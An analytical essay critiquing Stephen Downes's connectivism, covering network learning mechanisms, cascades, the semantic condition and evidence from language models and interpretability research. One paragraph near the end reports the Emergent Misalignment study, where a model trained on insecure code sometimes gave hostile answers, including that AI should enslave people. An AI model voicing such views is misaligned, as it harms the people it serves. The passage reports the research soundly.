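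Downes also has a more specific claim, which is that the same few mechanisms form connections in every kind of network. He listed four in *Connectivism as Learning Theory* (2014) and again in 2022:

- Hebbian learning
- contiguity, in which units that are near one another become connected
- backpropagation
- Boltzmann connection, in which the network settles into its most stable state, like a pond after somebody throws in a rock

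He thinks that these, and not descriptions of teaching methods, deserve the name "learning theories".

Contiguity is a property of a network's layout. Downes compares it to a convolutional network, a type often used for images. In such a network, the designer connects each unit to a small patch of neighbouring pixels, and backpropagation then sets the weights.

The Boltzmann entry mixes up two processes. In a Boltzmann machine, units switch on and off partly at random, with a preference for states that fit the weights. A setting called the temperature controls how random they are, and lowering it gradually lets the network settle. The weights stay fixed throughout. Learning is a separate step that does change them:

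$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\left(\langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{free}}\right)$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and the brackets mean an average. A connection strengthens if its two units are on together more often when the network is given data than when it runs freely. Downes says that the network reaches its stable state *by* adjusting its weights. This has the same problem as the metronome example, since a pond that has settled keeps no trace of the rock that disturbed it.

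Other parts of his account are wrong. He redescribes the Hebbian network as a "feed-forward neural network" or perceptron. "Hebbian" refers to how a network's weights change and does not specify its layout. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in one direction only, but every unit in the eight-unit Hebbian network fed back to every other.

Downes then says that feed-forward networks can only do linear regression, finding straight or curved lines through data, and can't learn complex relationships. Networks without hidden units are very limited, as Downes knew in 1990 when he wrote about "exclusive or". But George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a feed-forward network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired, given enough units. The convolutional networks that Downes credits with telling cats from dogs are usually feed-forward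 too.

Downes also puts the size of artificial networks at thousands of connections, "or in some cases millions". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion. He is right that the brain is larger, since it has something like a hundred trillion synapses, but his figure for artificial networks was too low by a factor of thousands or more. None of these mistakes refutes connectivism, but they matter because the theory claims to base its account of learning on the best current understanding of networks.

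The four mechanisms are even harder to find in a society. Backpropagation calculates exactly how much each connection contributed to an error. When a company loses money, its managers may argue about who was at fault, but nothing calculates each person's contribution. Downes admits that it isn't clear whether brains use backpropagation either. Frances Bell, commenting on the 2014 post, said she could see how weights applied to neurons but not to Facebook likes or Amazon reviews. Another reader suggested counting how often people make contact, and in which direction. The Hebbian rule fits people best, since those who keep doing the same things at the same time often become friends. The resemblance is plausible, but Downes offers no measurements to support it.

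### One network or two

Siemens and Downes disagree about where a learner's network ends. As Downes describes it, Siemens sees a single extended network, in which a person's knowledge is partly in her head and partly in Twitter, WordPress or her friends. Downes treats brains and societies as separate networks that interact. In his account, a brain perceives the social network, which affects the brain through communication.

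Suppose a student can't name the capital of France but can find it on her phone within seconds. On Siemens's view, the phone may be part of the network that holds the knowledge. Downes thinks she has access to something she could learn, but will know it only once the connections in her own brain have changed. His view is closer to how most people use the word "know", and it explains why he objects when people reduce connectivism to looking up answers on Google.

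But Downes's own definition of a connection favours Siemens. A friend's frown changes the state of neurons in anyone who sees it, so by that definition the friend and those neurons are connected. Perception and communication then count as connections too, and the two networks are one. Downes needs a further test to separate them, such as how dense the connections are or what kind of signal they carry. He wasn't always firm about the separation. In 2006 he approvingly quoted the network researcher Karen Stephenson: "I store my knowledge in my friends."

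### Cascades

If societies can know things, they can also go badly wrong. In 2006 Downes gave the examples of communities that invade Europe or commit mass suicide. He called such events cascades, in which something sweeps through a network from one entity to the next, and he also counted plagues, stock-market bubbles and chains of power failures as cascades. Cutting every connection would stop them, much as Newton escaped the plague by isolating himself, but it would also make it impossible for a society to know things.

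Downes gave a mathematical rule for cascades. If a signal has "more than an even chance" of passing from one entity to the next in a fully connected network, it will eventually reach every entity.

If "fully connected" means that everyone has a link to everyone else, each entity in a network of 101 can pass the signal to 100 others. If the chance of passing it along any one link is *p*, the first entity reaches 100*p* others on average, and the signal can take off once *p* is above about 1 in 100. At 2 in 100, it takes off about four times in five and then typically reaches around 80 of the 101. At 1 in 10, it misses somebody only about 0.3 per cent of the time. An even chance of passing the signal along each link is therefore more than enough, and is about fifty times the level at which the danger of such a spread begins.

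If "fully connected" instead means only that there is some path between any two entities, the rule is false. In a row of eleven entities, a signal with a 60 per cent chance of passing along each link gets from one end to the other about 0.6 per cent of the time. A 50 per cent chance is the right threshold in the special case where each entity has two new ones to pass the signal to.

Downes had earlier drawn nearly the opposite lesson about connections. In *Informational Cascades, Network Theory, and Behavioral Economics*, Michael Feldstein (2004) discussed Downes's view that groupthink is a cascade, and wanted people to manage networks to reduce the risk. Downes replied that management would increase the risk and that the best protection was to maximise connectivity. He argued in *Cascades and Connectivity* that a person with one friend will be strongly influenced by that friend, while a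 person with a hundred friends will hardly notice one friend's opinion. By 2006, though, he was writing that a fully connected network has no defence against jumping to conclusions.

Both claims can be true because they apply to different kinds of spread. Downes cited a model by the sociologist Duncan Watts in which an entity switches once a certain share of its neighbours has switched. If the share is 20 per cent, someone with three friends follows the first one to change, while someone with a hundred friends waits for twenty. Daniel Whitney, in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*, explains that cascades in this model become possible at about one connection per entity and stop at higher densities because most neighbours are stable. With a disease, by contrast, every extra contact adds risk, because healthy friends don't cancel out an infected one.

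As a remedy, Downes proposed either reducing the connections of the few best-connected entities or making everyone else's local network denser. Extra local connections may well protect people from a fad, but they would help spread a plague, or a rumour that people believe the first time they hear it. In a later comment on swine flu, Downes acknowledged that density is only one factor, and that vaccines and good health also slow the spread.

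### The semantic condition

The full remedy is what Downes calls the semantic condition. It has four parts, which he put as questions about how a group came to know something:

- Diversity: did the process include the widest possible range of views?
- Autonomy: did people contribute from their own knowledge and values, or for somebody who wanted to amplify one opinion?
- Interactivity: did the knowledge come from interaction between the members, or did someone merely add up their opinions?
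- Openness: can a new perspective get in and be heard?

There is a good mathematical argument for autonomy. If 101 observers each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all repeat what one of them said, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. But the same argument raises a problem for interactivity, because people who talk to one another before judging are no longer independent. Discussion can correct errors or spread them, and the four questions don't establish how much discussion is best.

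Downes presents the condition partly as a description. In 2006 he said that successful networks in fact follow his design principles, and in 2022 he called those principles hypotheses. In *The Semantic Condition*, a talk on open online courses, Downes (2013) treated the same four principles as design parameters. A 2017 video with the same title calls them principles for creating "meaning, truth and value in networks".

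Downes's criteria, such as autonomy and diversity, fit neurons awkwardly as descriptions. A neuron has no values of its own, so the 2022 paper redefines autonomy to mean that each entity sends signals according to its inputs and its internal state. By that definition every neuron is autonomous, but so is every metronome. Diversity is also hard to apply. Downes says that sameness among neurons would be a disaster, yet he notes that artificial networks use only a few types of neuron, and they work. Their units differ mainly in their weights. Metronomes that synchronise organise themselves by losing their diversity.

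A single impulse can also overwhelm a brain, and something very like this happens in an epileptic seizure. Closed networks can do well too. Downes gives the example of Apple, though he points out that the company benefits at its users' expense. His complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it suggests that calling a network "successful" already involves a view about who ought to benefit. The four requirements make more sense as ideals for a society, with some support from network theory, than as facts about networks in general.

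A model that one company trains centrally does well on Downes's criterion of interactivity, because its output comes from units acting on one another rather than from a count of votes. Its training text can also be diverse. In a passage quoted by George Veletsianos, Downes refers to the "thousands or millions of voices that feed into an AI". The model is only partly open, because a user can add a new perspective to a conversation but usually can't change the weights. Downes suggests that nothing in principle prevents an AI from drawing on a wider context.

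Autonomy is the difficult part of the condition. During training, every weight changes to reduce an error that the company chose. The units are autonomous only in the weak sense that metronomes are, and backpropagation, one of Downes's four mechanisms, is a form of central coordination. A separate problem arises if millions of people consult the same model, because it becomes the hub of a star-shaped network, the shape Downes considers most fragile. A central model could therefore meet much of the condition internally and still make the society around it less diverse.

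### Is there a new theory here?

Dron doubted that connectivism added anything to connectionism. When Downes posted his four mechanisms in April 2014, Dron replied that Downes's account of individual learning was connectionism under another name. He thought the extension to societies relied on similarities in the shape of networks that also hold for mobs, disease and traffic jams.

In *Response to Dron*, Downes agreed that connectivism draws on connectionism. He said that connectionism describes how networks learn, and connectivism applies that understanding to education. He thought most writers on education accept that the brain is a network "at some level" but then go back to talking about beliefs and mental models, whereas he takes the mechanism literally and applies it to teaching. He said that mobs don't learn because they are less diverse and less interactive than brains, and so less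 resistant to cascades.

He also compared himself to someone who counts dogs and sheep with the same arithmetic without thinking that dogs are sheep. Everyone knows that arithmetic works for both animals, but nobody has shown that one rule governs how both neurons and people form connections, so the comparison assumes what he needs to show. Downes conceded that whether such a rule exists is an empirical question that might take generations to settle.

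A brain has a fairly clear edge, but a researcher who studies a social network has to decide where it stops and whether to count messages, "follows" or shared tags. In his second reply, Dron argued that these choices already depend on a theory of what learning is, which makes the reasoning circular. This seems too strong, since every science chooses what to measure, and its predictions can still fail. Downes did predict that societies with parliaments would last longer than societies run by mobs, and that a loud buzzing would make it harder to learn. But as Dron pointed out, one can explain these effects without supposing that a society knows anything. He added that an evolutionary theory, in which ideas compete and the weak ones die out, would fit brains and societies about as well.

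Downes applies his network theory to teaching most clearly in a method he summarises as "Be the node." Students gather material, remix it, adapt it to their own purposes and pass it on, just as a neuron receives signals, processes them and fires. The method literally copies how a neuron sends a signal, but a neural network learns by changing its weights. As the counterpart to changing weights, Downes recommends practice and reflection, which is good advice and, as he admits, close to John Dewey's much older ideas.

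In 2008, Kop and Hill had also concluded that connectivism wasn't a separate learning theory, though it mattered for new ways of teaching that gave learners more control. They wanted a theory that researchers could test and that built on earlier studies, and they found little empirical research behind connectivism. They had a reservation even about its role in teaching, because Kop's own research had found that nearly all the adult students preferred a tutor's help, which is awkward for a theory that relies so much on autonomous learners.

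In 2014 Downes said he didn't care whether connectivism was a learning theory. This surprised Dron, given the title of the post that had started the argument. One of that post's readers had asked a more basic question, how a student learns to answer "2" to "1 + 1". Downes said that the student sees many examples of the question with its answer and then produces the answer herself. He admitted that this doesn't amount to understanding numbers.

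In *Recent Work in Connectivism*, Downes (2019) surveyed 44 works and found no evaluation that counted against the theory. However, most of the works applied or discussed connectivism, and a course based on it can go well for other reasons. Downes also reports that Siemens had come to think networks "insufficient", because the system around a network sets the rules for which connections can form.

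Two other critics in the survey, Clarà and Barberà, asked how a learner can recognise a pattern without already knowing that it is one. Connectionism gives Downes a good answer, because a Hebbian network picks up whatever combinations keep recurring, and nobody has to specify beforehand which ones matter. Clarà and Barberà's other complaint, that connectivism can't explain how concepts develop, is harder to answer with a network as small as the ones Downes studied in 1990.

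## Deep learning and language models as evidence for the theory

By 2019 Downes could point to far larger networks than the ones he had studied in 1990. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, had transformed image and speech recognition. In *Does Artificial Neural Network Support Connectivism Assumptions?*, Alaa AlDahdouh compared such networks with connectivism and concluded that they partly support it. In his newsletter that March, Downes (2019) summed up the answer as "yes, mostly", but said he would quibble with the mismatches AlDahdouh found.

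He also quoted AlDahdouh's view that the "only hope" lies in unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in examples without being told the right answers. A network that is corrected after every answer would fit behaviourism just as well as connectivism. Language models fall somewhere between these two kinds of training. Nobody has to label their training text, because the next word serves as the right answer, but the model still gets an exact error for every guess. Developers then usually train it further with rewards for good answers, which looks even more like behaviourism.

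About fifteen years after he and Siemens launched connectivism, Downes commented on an article about using artificial networks to understand the brain. He wrote, fairly guardedly, that it "supports in a way the assumptions underlying" the theory, but by 2025 he was putting the case more strongly.

### The completion game

In a talk to a Mexican audience on 20 May 2025, Downes (2025) asked people to finish phrases. "Bacon and..." mostly gets "eggs", he said. "Wayne" got Bruce Wayne, whereas Canadians would have said Wayne Gretzky, and one listener had no answer at all. Some people said Bieber for "Justin", while Downes said Trudeau. He then said this was "exactly what a large language model does".

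A language model does something similar with numbers. It gives every possible next word *w* a score *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$

If the only candidate words are "eggs", "cheese" and "Gretzky", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The scores depend on the weights, which depend on the training text, much as the listeners' answers depended on whether they had grown up with hockey.

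"Exactly" goes too far, though, because the game tests the kind of thinking that most resembles what a language model does. Answering "eggs" quickly is compatible with Fodor's language of thought, since he never denied that people have associations, only that reasoning consists of them.

Downes thinks it does. In another 2025 talk, *Reframing Togetherness*, he answered critics who call language models mere pattern matchers by saying that the brain is one too. The available text is an unedited machine transcript, which seems to render Fodor as "Jerry Porter", so the exact wording is unreliable, but his example is clear enough. In it, a person who reads a 3 matches its shape to patterns learned earlier, and later recognises in the same way that 3 × 3 is 9. That is plausible for a times table learned by heart, but less so for 347 × 286, which most people have to work out in steps.

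### What he grants to the models

Downes has been less consistent about what language models can do. When someone wrote that ChatGPT doesn't know anything because it has no consciousness, Downes asked what consciousness adds to knowing and pointed out that the standard definition of knowledge, justified true belief, doesn't mention it. The challenge is fair, but the definition is an odd one for him to use, since he rejects it himself and a machine would still need beliefs to meet it. When Tim Klapdor objected that AI only calculates the most probable answer, Downes replied that human knowledge is also nothing more than calculation. Yet in the same post he agreed that AI was not yet intelligent, though he thought it could be one day.

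Writing about a commercial system that keeps its reasoning engine separate from its language model, Downes also recommended treating language models as "communications interfaces, not reasoning devices". Elsewhere, he rejected the claim that a language model can only repeat majority opinion, and said that it can produce theories. He also accepted some neuroscientists' view that human thinking is largely independent of language, and concluded that language models "will not in the long run give us the AI we want".

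The remark about interfaces doesn't fit what the models can do now. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems and writing their proofs in ordinary language. An interface that only put another system's reasoning into words couldn't have found those proofs. By 2026, mathematicians were using such models in their research.

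This contradicts one of Downes's remarks but also gives his theory some support, because the reasoning came from a trained network. The support is only partial, because such models work through hard problems by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Sentences therefore play a part in their reasoning, as they do when a person works on paper.

### Word order and meaning

In *Reframing Togetherness*, Downes also claimed that training ignores the content of a text and picks up only the order of its words. A model trained on *War and Peace*, he said, learns that "and then" is common and "and but" is rare, but not that the book is about the Napoleonic Wars. He admitted that he was oversimplifying. In a written version, he also mentions associations between words.

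He is right that the model trains only on sequences of words. But it could still learn other things, because knowing what a text is about can help to predict how it continues. A reader guessing what follows "Napoleon entered Moscow in September" will do better if she knows the year.

Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a network on lists of moves and never gave it the board or the rules. They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's activity. The probe got about 98 per cent of squares right, compared with about 74 per cent when it read a network with random weights. When they altered the first network's activity to change a square's colour, that network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had learned something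 very like the board from the order of the moves.

A network that learns to predict something well doesn't always learn the laws behind it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to give the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

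Downes's other writing doesn't support a sharp line between order and meaning either. He praised an article according to which a model that learns to continue "The cat sat on the mat because..." is learning about causality. In early 2026 he discussed work by Gary Lupyan and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who found that language models can make sense of passages in which nonsense strings replace most of the content words. Downes took this to mean that the models find "indicators of meaning we didn't know were there". This fits his theory better than the claim about word order does. In the bacon talk he said that a word's meaning is based on how it is embedded in a person's network. If so, a network that has learned how words go together has learned some of their meaning.

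### From machines to minds

Downes argues, in outline, that artificial networks now recognise faces, write and solve problems without hand-written rules, and that because the brain is a network too, human knowledge is probably of the same kind. In a post on Arturo Nereu's article *Am I an LLM?*, Downes (2026) granted that people have always compared the brain to the latest invention, but said that this time they designed the machine to mimic the brain's physical structure.

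The success of these networks does refute one kind of claim. Downes (2026) observed that cognitive scientists often argue that people must have some feature because nothing else could do the job. Once a network without that feature does the job, the argument fails. The claim that systematic language needs a hand-built symbol processor failed in this way, and I think this is the most valuable support he gets from deep learning.

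It is harder to show how people actually do the job. Let *C* be the view that human thought works by connections alone, *L* the language-of-thought view, and *S* the success of artificial networks. By Bayes's rule,

$\frac{P(C\mid S)}{P(L\mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(S\mid C)}{P(S\mid L)}$

Suppose somebody in 1990 gave networks a 90 per cent chance of mastering language if *C* was true and a 30 per cent chance if *L* was true. Their success should triple her odds in favour of *C*. These figures are invented, and most of the disagreement is about the 30 per cent. Somebody who expected networks to succeed either way, because a large network can approximate what a symbol processor computes, should hardly change her mind. Fodor's side didn't expect networks to succeed, so they should change their minds somewhat.

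Networks that produce the same output can also be organised quite differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One evolved on a website where visitors chose which images to breed from, while the other learned the finished picture by ordinary training. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but changing a weight in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense.

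Learning poses an even harder problem for Downes, because he holds that a theory of learning must explain how connections form. Language models form theirs through backpropagation, which he grants brains may not use. If brains don't, a language model may show what a network can know but not how a person learns it.

Large models also train on far more words than a child hears, trillions compared with perhaps a hundred million by her early teens. Answering a similar complaint, Downes said that a person with nothing but Reddit posts would also need a lot of them to learn to read, and that people have a wider range of experience from all their senses. A little evidence supports this. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word, the network chose the right picture out of four about six times in ten, which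 is well above chance but far short of a child's command of language.

Direct comparisons with brains have given mixed results. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Yet networks trained to recognise objects can predict fairly well how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to pictures. In 2025 Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto tested the reverse and found that the monkey's neurons predicted many of the network's units poorly. Between two monkeys, neurons predicted each other's responses about equally well in both directions. These networks therefore seem to do much of what the monkey's visual cortex does, along with a good deal that it doesn't. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) reports "hidden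 mismatches" in networks of this type.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) compared language models at successive stages of training with activity in the language areas of people's brains. The similarity between model and brain followed the models' grasp of grammar more closely than their knowledge of the world or their reasoning, which kept improving. This is consistent with Downes's remark that thinking is largely independent of language. It also means a model can resemble the brain's language areas without resembling the rest of the brain.

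Downes (2026) wrote in June that neural networks and brains overlap but "are not the same". This summarizes the evidence well, and it is a much weaker claim than "exactly".

Some critics reject even the comparison. In *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles*, a reply to an article by Downes, Monett (2026) denies that AI can review or summarise a text, and remarks that reviewers don't work by multiplying matrices. But neurons, which pass on chemical and electrical signals, don't review texts either, and Downes had already asked in his post about Reddit whether the chemicals in a neuron understand anything. He attributes his view of such matters partly to reading Paul Churchland when he was younger.

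### Bodies

A better objection is that a language model's network isn't connected to the world as a human speaker is. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the philosopher Cheryl Chen says that somebody who remarks that it's raining has usually felt rain, and that real understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT isn't. Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann develop the objection further in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They argue that people who credit language models with human language assume that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that data can contain all of it. In their view, speaking is something people do with their bodies and with other people, and it is precarious because a conversation can go wrong and the speaker can lose a friend. A language model has only the words from such conversations.

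Downes called the article "really wrong, but wrong in some interesting ways". He said he knew nobody who would claim that language models are complete in either sense. He added that they aren't computational in the sense under attack, which he took to mean running on a set of rules. This answers the charge that their defenders must think of the mind as a rule-following computer, but it doesn't cover bodies, other people or risk.

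Downes came closer to the issue at the end of July 2026, when he noted that there is no consensus on what understanding is. He distinguished being able to explain something by a theory from just grasping it, as when someone understands that murder is wrong. A few weeks later, he argued that if understanding is only a matter of knowing what words mean, all an AI needs is a second kind of input besides text, such as touch. The leading models already take in images and sound, so by that standard they understand words now. Chen, Grimm and colleagues are more cautious in *Machine understanding*, where they say that language models appear to have some understanding of language.

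A camera gives a model more to learn from but doesn't make it a participant with something at stake. Connectivism could accommodate this, since it doesn't limit a person's connections to the brain or exclude her muscles and skin. But a text-only model would then be weaker evidence about people than Downes suggests in his talks.

### Looking inside a network

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have had some success in finding out what a network has learned by inspecting it. This would seem impossible if, as Downes held in 2006, no standard set of connections corresponds to the belief about Paris. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had memorised the whole answer or worked it out by first identifying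 Texas as the state.

The researchers first trained a stand-in for the model, built from "features". Each feature corresponds to a pattern over many of the model's units, and only a few are active at a time. They traced how the features affected one another and found that those for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they then replaced the Texas pattern in Claude itself with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". With the pattern for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople".

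So inspection can show some of the knowledge in a network. The result also counts against Downes's later view that distributed patterns don't represent anything, because this one tracks Texas and the model uses it to produce the right capital. The model would output "Sacramento" after the swap whatever anyone called the pattern, which is a reply to Downes if he objects that a researcher supplied the label "Texas".

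Another case supports Downes's theory better. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the size of the sum and the other computing its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. This illustrates well Downes's distinction between having the knowledge and having the words.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. It also doesn't explain how the model computes which earlier words to attend to.

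Single units are usually less informative than features. In 2026 Downes singled out a passage about a lecture by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, which said that many neurons "respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs". He was right to expect this. Some knowledge doesn't divide neatly into features either. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in the space of its possible activity. The researchers could read the count from this representation, although it is nothing like a sentence.

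### Whether two networks know the same thing

Downes claims that knowledge is personal, so that one person's belief about Paris is literally different from another's. A difference in connections is not enough to support this claim, because reordering the hidden units of an artificial network, together with their connections, does not change its output. A layer of eight hidden units has 40,320 possible orders, all of which produce the same output. A better test is whether separately trained networks relate things to one another in the same way.

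In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues measured how similarly two models represent the same items. For each item, they found the ten others that each model placed closest to it, and the score was the fraction that the two lists shared. Better language models matched vision models more closely, and the researchers proposed that models are converging on a single representation of reality. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16.

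The evidence is stronger for models that all work on text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one model's vectors into another's without training on matched pairs. This could hardly work unless the two models arranged texts in similar ways. However, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, although models were still similar to some extent in which items they placed near each other.

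The completion game also roughly tests which words are neighbours for a person. Eggs are close to bacon for most people, while "Wayne" has different neighbours for people in Mexico and Canada. Connectivism predicts that models trained on much the same internet text should agree about a good deal, just as it predicts that people with different lives will disagree. Knowledge would then be personal to the extent that experience is, and two people with similar experience could know the same thing about Paris.

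### Learning from how people behave

In an interview, Panke's *If we want better AI, we have to become better people* (2025), Downes concludes that AI will pick up how people behave because it learns from what they write, film and build. He thinks regulations and lists of principles can at most set limits. He says that "AI learns from people, not from principles," and that students do too.

Training examples strongly influence a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The effect went away when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The model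 had apparently learned something from the assistant's behaviour in the examples as well as from the code.

Written principles can also influence what a model learns. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles. Training the model on the rewritten answers made it less harmful. Downes could say that the model still learned from examples, but the principles determined the content of those examples.

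Downes also says in the interview that each person has only a little influence over what AI learns, and that giving a few people a lot would be worse. But developers choose the training text, examples and rewards, so a few people already have far more influence over a model's behaviour than the millions whose writing it learns from.
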